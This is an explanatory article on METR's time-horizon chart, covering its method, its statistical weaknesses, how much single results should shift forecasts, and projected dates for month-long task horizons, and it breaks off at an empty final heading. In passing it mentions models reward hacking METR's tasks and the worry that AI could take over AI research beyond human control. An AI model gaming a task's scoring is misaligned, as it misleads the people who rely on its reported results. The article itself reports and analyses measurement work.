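# Using AI capability trend charts to choose safety research directions

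## The chart and the disagreement over acting on it

The METR time-horizon chart plots leading AI models since 2019 by release date and by the length of task they complete about half the time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published the chart in March 2025 and has added newer models since. The first models on it complete tasks that take a person a few seconds, and the latest complete tasks that take many hours. The points lie close to a straight line on the chart's scale.

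The chart soon drew attention well beyond AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described it as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also have a practical reason to follow it. A project that needs five years to produce useful results is a poor choice if the systems it is meant for arrive in two. Some of these researchers therefore use the chart to estimate when such systems will arrive and choose their work partly on that basis, while others think the chart cannot support such a choice.

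### How METR builds the chart

AI models are usually measured on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks scored by the share solved. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper, explained the problem with benchmarks in *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast. Models do badly on a new benchmark, then developers improve them until they solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. Someone then writes a harder benchmark, and its scores can't be compared with those on the old one. METR wanted a single vertical axis with room for both GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and the far more capable systems of 2025, so it chose the time a task takes a skilled person.

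For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people attempting the tasks. These were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The team collected more than 800 of these timed attempts, called human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task is two hours long (the ordinary average would be two and a half). The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no baselines.

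Next the models attempt the same tasks. Each model runs inside a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands on a computer, see the results and continue. The 2025 paper covers 12 leading models and four that were just behind them, with about eight runs of each task per model. A scoring program grades every run. When a task allows partial scores, METR sets a threshold at human performance, so that each run counts as either a success or a failure.

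Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits a curve to that decline:

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta \times (\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the task's human time, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each model. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half when x is zero. So when *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is 50%. The model's time horizon is therefore *h*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

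A made-up model shows how this works. Suppose it succeeds in 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 120 minutes and β = 1 fits all three exactly. For the half-hour tasks, log 120 − log 30 is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the logistic function of 1.39 is 0.8. The curve also fills in lengths that the model never attempted, such as one-hour tasks, where it predicts 67%. (With β = 1 one can do this in one's head, because the odds of success are simply *h* divided by *t*: two to one for the one-hour task.)

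The same curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives its formula as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For the made-up model, this is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the model's time horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

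Finally, METR plots each model's *h* against the date its developer announced it. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so the step from 30 minutes to one hour is as tall as the step from four hours to eight, and steady doubling makes a straight line. METR fits a line through the successive leading models, and its slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months in the 2025 paper. The lowest point is GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds. The highest in that paper is o3, an OpenAI model from the spring of 2025, at 110 minutes.

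The hours on the chart are the time people need for the tasks, though they are often misread as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they do complete several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for the chart. The 50% success rate combines tasks a model can always do with tasks it never can. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

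### What the tasks are

METR tested the models on its 2025 task suite, which had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench, a collection of machine learning research problems, supplied seven, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 were SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) tasks, single steps that take one to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023.

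The tasks include picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes people three seconds, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

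Nearly all of these tasks are computer work done by people who write code, and METR chose them on purpose. Rein told AXRP that METR worries most about AI systems taking over AI research and speeding up progress beyond anyone's control, so it most needs to know how good they are at software and machine learning. These tasks are also much easier to grade automatically than, say, fiction. Rein acknowledged that AI developers concentrate on the same skills, so the chart may overstate the models' abilities in other areas.

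METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks these down into 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the 66 short ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, and so a slightly different underlying trend.

On May 8, 2026, METR added the early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice on the chart page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That model is still the last point in an independent reanalysis from October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the chart has no reliable figure for the best systems of late 2026.

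### The case for planning by the chart

Anyone who chooses between a long project and a short one is already guessing how much time is left. People who favour using the chart think it is the best available basis for that guess. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) credits METR with putting very different kinds of task on a common scale, and treats the clarity of the trend as a sign that the scale measures something real.

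Kwa and colleagues have a more technical reason for confidence in the trend. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for models. If the tasks in the suite are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. Because these errors move together, the slope of the trend line is more reliable than any single point on it. Kwa and colleagues estimate that even if all the horizons were off by a factor of ten, AI agents would be doing a large share of days-long or weeks-long software tasks within a decade.

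Rein told AXRP that he had been extremely sceptical of putting calendar time on the horizontal axis, because progress seemed to depend on which company happened to get which chips. But the trend turned out to be robust, and this changed his mind about whether such abstract models of progress can be informative.

In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026) wants a measure of this kind to do for AI what the Keeling curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, did for climate policy. He argues that AI agents able to complete week-long tasks unsupervised pose very different problems from agents that can manage only minutes of work, and that people can prepare if they know which kind is coming.

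Beth Barnes, who runs METR, put the case more urgently in *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, an interview recorded in February 2025, a month before the chart came out. She thought it would not be surprising if AI systems could improve themselves without human help within two years. With stakes this high, she argued, people should act unless they can be confident that such systems are not coming soon. A rough trend is enough to support that argument, because it undermines the assumption that there are decades to spare. It is much less help to someone choosing between a two-year project and a four-year one, who may need more precision.

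### The case against

During 2025, the horizons of the best models moved through the range from one to four hours, where the suite then had just 14 tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody should revise research priorities, or much else, on the basis of so few tasks. Most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which test skills that AI companies deliberately train for. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by collecting more practice material of the same sort. On this view, the chart is noisy and relies on a narrow set of tasks on which progress is likely to be fastest.

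The same post's bolder claim, that the straight line follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve, did not hold up well. A METR employee replied in the comments with a cruder curve and still got exponential growth, though with much wider error bars. Another reader assumed no fixed curve and found a similar trend. The post's author then moved towards the view that the choice of curve does not matter, but still worried about what the companies train for. Nguyen and Fithian criticize METR's curve but do not dispute the exponential growth, and they point out that release dates are not used to calculate the horizons.

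Another commenter under the post made a subtler complaint about what a doubling means. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly double GPT-5's. The commenter accepted that METR had done real empirical work to justify converting scores to hours. But the chart looks dramatic largely because of that conversion, and it is hard to believe that Opus 4.5 was twice as good at anything a reader cares about. This matters a good deal because people planning research respond to the doublings rather than to the five-percentage-point difference.

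Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data and found that four different shapes of growth fit it equally well but lead to different forecasts. A forecast horizon would still describe only self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. Someone whose project depends on when AI systems can deceive their overseers, or run a laboratory's research, needs a further argument linking the horizon to those abilities.

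### Who plans by it

Researchers do use the chart in this way, though the evidence that it influences them is better than the evidence of how much. Steinhardt's essay urges technically skilled people to spend their careers building tools for measuring and overseeing AI systems, and it offers time horizons as a leading example of a measurement that can guide strategy. The advice would mostly stand without the chart, since it rests on precedents from climate policy and food safety.

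Rein said the trend had made him much more interested in economics, which is a shift in attention but not yet a new project. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January 2026 update, draws timelines directly from the chart, meaning a person's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level. It says the recent pace, about tenfold a year, suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what skilled people can), even though it predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027.

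In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster uses horizons to check her own judgement. She published predictions for the year on January 14, 2026, and about a month later her software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative to her. By then she had joined METR, and she calls its approach the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

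The critics describe the habit as widespread. According to shash42, the AI safety community makes "huge updates in timelines, and research priorities" because of the chart. This is one observer's impression, not a survey, but shash42 had no reason to exaggerate the chart's importance. Nguyen and Fithian also credit the chart with helping to prompt campaigning for a slowdown in AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

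### The ground in between

Most of the people named so far fall between the two extremes. The post that asks everyone to stop over-reading the chart also calls it an excellent idea and praises METR for drawing attention to long tasks.

Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, may be the clearest example of an intermediate view. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), he wrote that he still believes the core results, but that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. He defends the slope of the long-run trend and a rough date of around 2030 for month-long tasks, but puts little weight on the exact horizon of any particular model. He also warns against converting horizons directly into estimates of research speedup, because that would require knowing how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting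 for it and checking its output, which few have measured. An AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer.

Nguyen and Fithian also want to keep the measure but read it more carefully. They found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on the chart. They propose publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons to reveal ranges like this.

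So the two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Few of them deny that the line exists. They disagree about how much a person may infer from it, and that inference has several steps. Consider a researcher who sees a new point on the chart and drops a slow project for a quick one. To get there, the researcher has to accept all of the following:

1. The result is accurate enough to count as news about the model.
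2. Together with the earlier results, it supports a particular slope.
3. Extrapolation, which means extending the trend line beyond the data, gives a usable date for some longer horizon, such as a month of work.
4. A model with that horizon on METR's tasks would have the ability that the project depends on, for instance the ability to automate AI research.
5. If that ability arrives on that date, the quick project is the better choice.

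The 14 tasks are a problem for the first step, and Moss's four growth curves are a problem for the third. Kwa's warning about research speed concerns the fourth. The fifth gets the least attention in these disputes, perhaps because more data from METR can't settle it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't change the choice of project if the slow project would be the best one whether the ability arrives in 2028 or in 2032.

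## How much one new result should change your mind

On December 19, 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with an estimated horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest it had published. The previous longest was 2 hours and 53 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

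One LessWrong commenter conceded that he would probably lose a bet that horizons would level off below eight hours. Another complained that people were revising their views on the speed of AI progress far too much because of one data point. Shashwat Goel, who posts there as shash42, published *How to game the METR plot* the same day.

The same test runs gave Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32. The record had therefore risen by two thirds at a 50% success rate, while the new model fell slightly short of it at 80%. The results differ because Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to 16. A model that does better on longer tasks than on shorter ones gets a shallow fitted curve, which falls to 80% at a relatively short task length and to 50% at a relatively long one.

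METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the ones it has, refits the curve, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was high because METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR said so at the time, and added that it would be surprised if the true horizon were more than 20 hours.

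### Fourteen tasks

The clearest example of Goel's objection to the 14 tasks lasting one to four hours is an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a published horizon of 59 minutes. It solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, which seems to suggest a longer horizon. But it solved none of the six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the estimate from the fitted curve. Goel suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity for safety reasons. If he was right, that caution shortened the published horizon.

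The objection is a little too strong. METR fits each curve to all the tasks, so results on 20-minute and ten-hour tasks also help to locate the 50% point. A reader who used only the tasks near that point got wider intervals because that left out the other results. Another commenter noticed that Opus 4.5 had improved most on tasks of four to 16 hours, outside Goel's range. But the estimate is still imprecise, because long tasks were scarce too. The suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only six of them.

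Kwa largely agrees with Goel on this point. In his January 2026 post for METR, he said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they grew as models approached the limits of METR's task suite. He sees little point in caring whether a new model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

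These intervals also omit some uncertainty, because METR treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) relaxed that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the intervals became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the workers METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the people a reader has in mind, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time barely changed in any of these tests.

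One commenter tried to check the Opus 4.5 figure against other benchmarks, using the pace of improvement between two versions of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model as the normal schedule. Opus 4.5 was about four and a half months ahead of that schedule on METR's 50% horizon, but only a little over a month ahead on an index that combines many benchmarks. It was on schedule on a set of programming problems and about a month behind on METR's 80% horizon. He concluded that a 50% horizon of 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic than 289. However, he assumed that Opus and Sonnet improve at the same pace, and METR's next measurement moved up, away from his estimate.

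### What happened to the estimates afterwards

In January 2026 METR measured Opus 4.5 again on its enlarged suite, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). The upper limit had improved from about 20 hours, but the interval still contained both of Kwa's figures, 3.5 and 6.5 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

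Older results changed more than the new one. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests. When it ran the old tasks on both systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other, while o3 went from 94 to 78. Some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs. Because one model's score can differ this much on the same tasks, a 20% lead may not mean that the leading model is more capable.

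Then METR found a mistake in its own method. Until March 3, 2026, its curve-fitting program included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. According to METR, removing the penalty cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours and 59 minutes.

The same review tried other defensible ways of analysing the Opus 4.6 results:

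| Treatment of the same test runs | Opus 4.6 time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjustment for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row gives the model a better record than it really had, yet its horizon falls by three hours. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve has to flatten to fit those failures, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve can drop more steeply. The adjustment in the third row is much less certain. It rests on an estimate that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and the reviewer could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler's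 correction for failed attempts changes the horizons in the opposite direction, so it would be rash to conclude that the published horizons are too long.

All these analyses became so sensitive because the task suite was close to saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains why saturation makes METR's intervals much wider. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones available. The interval for its estimate ran from five to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

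METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of the early Claude Mythos Preview. METR also checks its runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the points without properly doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. These decisions matter more on the longest tasks, where changing the score on a single task can move the horizon by hours.

Testing models on longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, if anyone would take a month off work to do it. Some people have instead converted other capability measures into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a chart that puts the strongest models of autumn 2026 at 30 to 40 hours. Benjamin Todd, who made the chart,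 calculated those horizons from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring them, so they contain no evidence about long tasks beyond what went into the index.

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than any in the old suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Comparing the new figures with the old ones requires care, because in January a change of tasks alone cut a GPT-4 time horizon by more than half.

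### A worked update

Suppose a researcher had followed the chart through 2025 and then saw the Opus 4.5 result. The standard way to update her estimate is to take a weighted average of what she expected and what METR measured, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. This is easiest to calculate in doublings, because the chart's vertical axis is scaled that way.

Her expectation could have come from the trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the best model would reach about 3.3 hours by late November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The answer also depends on how uncertain she was. If we assume a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, she gave about a two-in-three chance that the true value was between 2.2 and five hours.

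For the measurement, the uncertainty comes from the published interval. Its upper end is 11.2 times its lower end, which is 3.5 doublings. A 95% interval covers about 3.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.9 doublings. METR's 4.8 hours exceeds her 3.3 by log₂(4.8/3.3), or 0.54 doublings. The weight she should give the new result is

$$w = \frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.9^2} = \frac{0.36}{1.17} \approx 0.31$$

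and her estimate therefore moves by 0.31 × 0.54, or about 0.17 doublings. She now thinks the horizon is about 3.7 hours. If the doubling time stays the same, every later milestone arrives 0.17 doubling times sooner. That is about three weeks if horizons double every four months, and five weeks if they double every seven. Had she simply replaced her forecast with METR's figure, she would have moved all her dates forward by two to four months.

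Other reasonable inputs give somewhat larger shifts. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, and if she uses only the lower half to judge the noise, the shift grows to between four and seven weeks. Someone with twice her initial uncertainty should move by six to eleven weeks. Only a very vague prior expectation would justify moving by several months.

The calculation so far assumes that the doubling time is known. The result was also weak evidence that progress itself had sped up, though some people read it that way. Starting again from GPT-5's 138 minutes, a four-month doubling time predicts about 4.3 hours for late November and a seven-month one predicts 3.3. With noise of 0.9 doublings, a result of 4.8 hours favours the faster rate by only 1.2 to one, so a person who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the faster one 54%. A commenter under *How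 to game the METR plot* was dismayed to see people make dramatic revisions based on one or a few bits of surprise. One bit means odds of two to one, so by this calculation the result provided less than one bit.

### Whether comparisons are safer

Defenders of the chart can reply that most readers care less about the exact hours than about whether a new model beats the old ones and by how much. Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor don't change the ratio between two models, and these include the systematic errors in human times that ErnestScribbler examined. Kwa accepts the argument but says only that the error bars on comparisons are "a bit smaller".

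The re-measurement in January suggests that he was right to be cautious. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Opus 4.5 was ahead both times, but its lead shrank from a full doubling to a little over half of one. The researcher in the example also shouldn't just rerun her sum with 320 minutes in place of 289, because a forecast made from the new GPT-5 figure would have been higher too.

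Comparing two models cancels only the errors they share. When METR removed the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from four machine learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0 to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 had succeeded 86 to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. It was the better model, but much of its apparent lead came from these four tasks, which happened to suit it.

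### Results that deserve a large update

A single result can justify a big change of mind if it separates two views that predicted clearly different things. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes such a case from August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). He had earlier thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant horizons of eight hours by then. Nothing like that happened, and the upper end of GPT-5's interval was only 4 hours and 41 minutes. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. If we allow each view the same 0.6 doublings of uncertainty as before, and centre the slower view on what METR measured, GPT-5's result favours the slower view over the eight-hour view by about thirteen to one. Although it was close to the trend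 line, this result was far stronger evidence than the record Opus 4.5 set four months later.

The other large revision of this period came mainly from an investigation inside Anthropic rather than from the chart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the results. The central figure, given in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval lies above one, so unlike the Opus 4.5 result, this one clearly favours acceleration over no acceleration. The result also covers unreleased models that never appeared on the public chart.

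The result has weaknesses that a statistical interval cannot capture. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, but Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders have good reason to believe that Anthropic's models were improving faster, but less reason to be confident about the cause.

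Many people shortened their timelines because of that report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a major update was probably wise but meant they had misjudged things earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. In a follow-up, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asked whether people were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. His criticism is fair to anyone who ignored the companies' statements and then changed their mind all at once. But outsiders had good reason to discount what AI companies say about their own progress, and an independent investigation is stronger evidence than another company announcement.

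Mowshowitz's argument also applies to someone who assumed AI systems would need decades to manage a full day's programming and then sees the METR chart for the first time. She should change her mind a great deal because of the six years of results it shows. Whether the latest model scored three hours or six would make almost no difference to her.

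## Fitting the line and projecting a date

METR's chart runs from a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 21,600-fold increase, or 14.4 doublings in seven years. Suppose Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours, so that METR overestimated it by a factor of two, an error big enough to reverse the order of the leading models. The line would be only slightly less steep, with 13.4 doublings between the two models and an average doubling time of 6.3 months instead of 5.8.

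Kwa's main defence of the chart is that measurement errors don't change its slope much. In his January 2026 post for METR, he says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope is much the same either way. He also thinks errors in the human times would have little effect on the doubling time, even if they grew with task length, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

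The defence is much weaker over short periods. METR's January 2026 figures are 121 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Together they imply a doubling every five months. The doubling time would be 18 months if Opus 4.5's true horizon were half the published figure, and three months if it were twice that figure. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that, although the chart shows a trend over several years, its intervals are too wide to separate models that users can easily tell apart, such as GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 15 months later.

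Kwa also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated the lengths of the longer tasks, it may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run slope would still hold, but people who shortened their timelines in 2025 and 2026 were mostly responding to the speed-up.

### Three doubling times from one chart

The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. METR published these figures in January 2026 for its original task suite and the enlarged one. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them, and the last column converts the newer figures into growth per year.

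| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two long-run figures agree partly because they share data. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged suite, so it combined their old results with the new ones.

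The drop from 165 days to 131 came mainly from a change in the test suite. On the enlarged suite, the GPT-4 models had shorter horizons and GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had longer ones, which made the line steeper. The shift is quite large for two suites that share most of their tasks. METR points out that the new figure is inside the old interval, but that interval allows for an entirely fresh set of tasks.

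Anyone who picks 2024 as the starting year after looking at the chart may just be choosing the steepest part. This concern is only partly justified, because METR suggested the acceleration before most of the evidence for it existed. The first version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), said that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* says that only six data points supported the suggestion at the time, and the following year's models fitted the faster rate.

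The steeper lines are short, which makes them sensitive to errors at their lower end as well as their upper one. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's logistic curve with a more flexible one, the horizons between two and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Those horizons belong to models of the GPT-4 era, where the lines fitted to data since 2023 and 2024 begin.

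### From a slope to a date

To project a date, divide the target horizon by the current one, count the doublings and multiply by the doubling time:

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current}}\right)$$

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. That is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings. The table also shows the result of starting from 5 hours and 20 minutes, one of METR's lowest alternative estimates for the same model.

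| Slope used | One-month horizon, starting from 12 h | Starting from 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (196 days) | February 2028 | October 2028 |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| Since 2024 (89 days) | January 2027 | April 2027 |

If the current horizon is 12 hours, the choice of slope moves the projected date by 13 months. Cutting the current horizon by more than half moves the date by three to eight months. A planner therefore gains more from thinking about which slope to believe than from arguing over the latest model's score.

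METR calculated all three slopes before March 2026, when it removed the penalty on steep curves from its fitting program. That penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, which made the trend look steeper than it was. The effect on the projected dates is small. The trend line since 2024 covers about six doublings, and taking 20% off the last horizon removes a third of a doubling. The doubling time then rises from 89 days to about 94, which moves the projected date from January 2027 to late January 2027.

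The slowest slope gives a one-month horizon in February 2028, which is earlier than METR's own projections. Kwa and colleagues extended their line in March 2025 and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031, and in January 2026 Kwa still gave 2030. Much of the gap comes from the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every 196 days from there leads to a one-month horizon in February 2029. The same slope gives February 2028 when it starts a year later from Opus 4.6, because horizons doubled 3.6 times during that year instead of the 1.9 times expected at that slope.

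The February 2028 date therefore assumes that the gains in the fast year were real but that the faster pace has now ended. That view is coherent but rather specific. Someone who thinks the recent scores are above the old line by luck should start from the line and expect a later date, while someone who thinks the pace has changed for good should use one of the steeper slopes, which give dates in 2027.

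### How much of the line comes from the method

In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel claims that the logistic curve produces a straight line "almost tautologically". To support this, he recovered the trend without the results on individual tasks, using only each model's overall score, the list of task lengths, and a steepness β fixed at 0.7 for every model.

Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one second to 16 hours, a range of 15.8 doublings. If a model solves every task up to some length and none beyond it, its horizon doubles with every 6.3 percentage points it gains on the suite. So Goel is right that the horizon adds little information beyond the score.

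But the method doesn't determine when the gains arrive. In the imaginary suite, a seven-month doubling time requires the score to rise by about 11 points every year. If the best models hadn't improved for a year, the line would have been flat for that year. One commenter made this point to Goel. Goel himself asked what would have broken the trend, and guessed that models would have had to go months without progress. That could have happened, so the straight line is a finding about AI development.

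The replies to Goel also showed that the choice of a logistic curve matters little. The reader who assumed no fixed curve estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, and included in the interval every length at which the data could not rule out 50%. These intervals were wider than METR's because a logistic fit also uses tasks of very different lengths. In METR's March 2026 review, a range of alternative curves changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5, and most other models' by less. A factor of 1.5 is about 0.6 of a doubling, on a trend line that covers 14 doublings.

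Another commenter was suspicious of the logarithmic scale instead. If METR assumes that ability is naturally measured in doublings of task length, then its finding that ability grows steadily is a little circular. Kwa answered that difficulty does seem to work this way. A task one level up usually consists of several tasks from the level below, so each level multiplies the time. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back.

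Nguyen and Fithian have since provided a better test. They gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Because the ability scores have no natural unit, they rescaled the scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Steady growth is therefore not an artefact of converting scores into hours. They suggest that METR's method may track this underlying ability more closely than it tracks true time horizons.

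That is more reassuring about the past than about the projection. The projected date for a one-month horizon assumes that ability will keep rising and that difficulty will keep increasing with task length as it has so far. METR's suite contains no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length, and they warn that there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among longer tasks. The horizon could jump from a day to a month with no change in the pace of AI development if month-long tasks are not much harder than day-long ones, and it could stall if they are far harder.

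### What might be driving the trend

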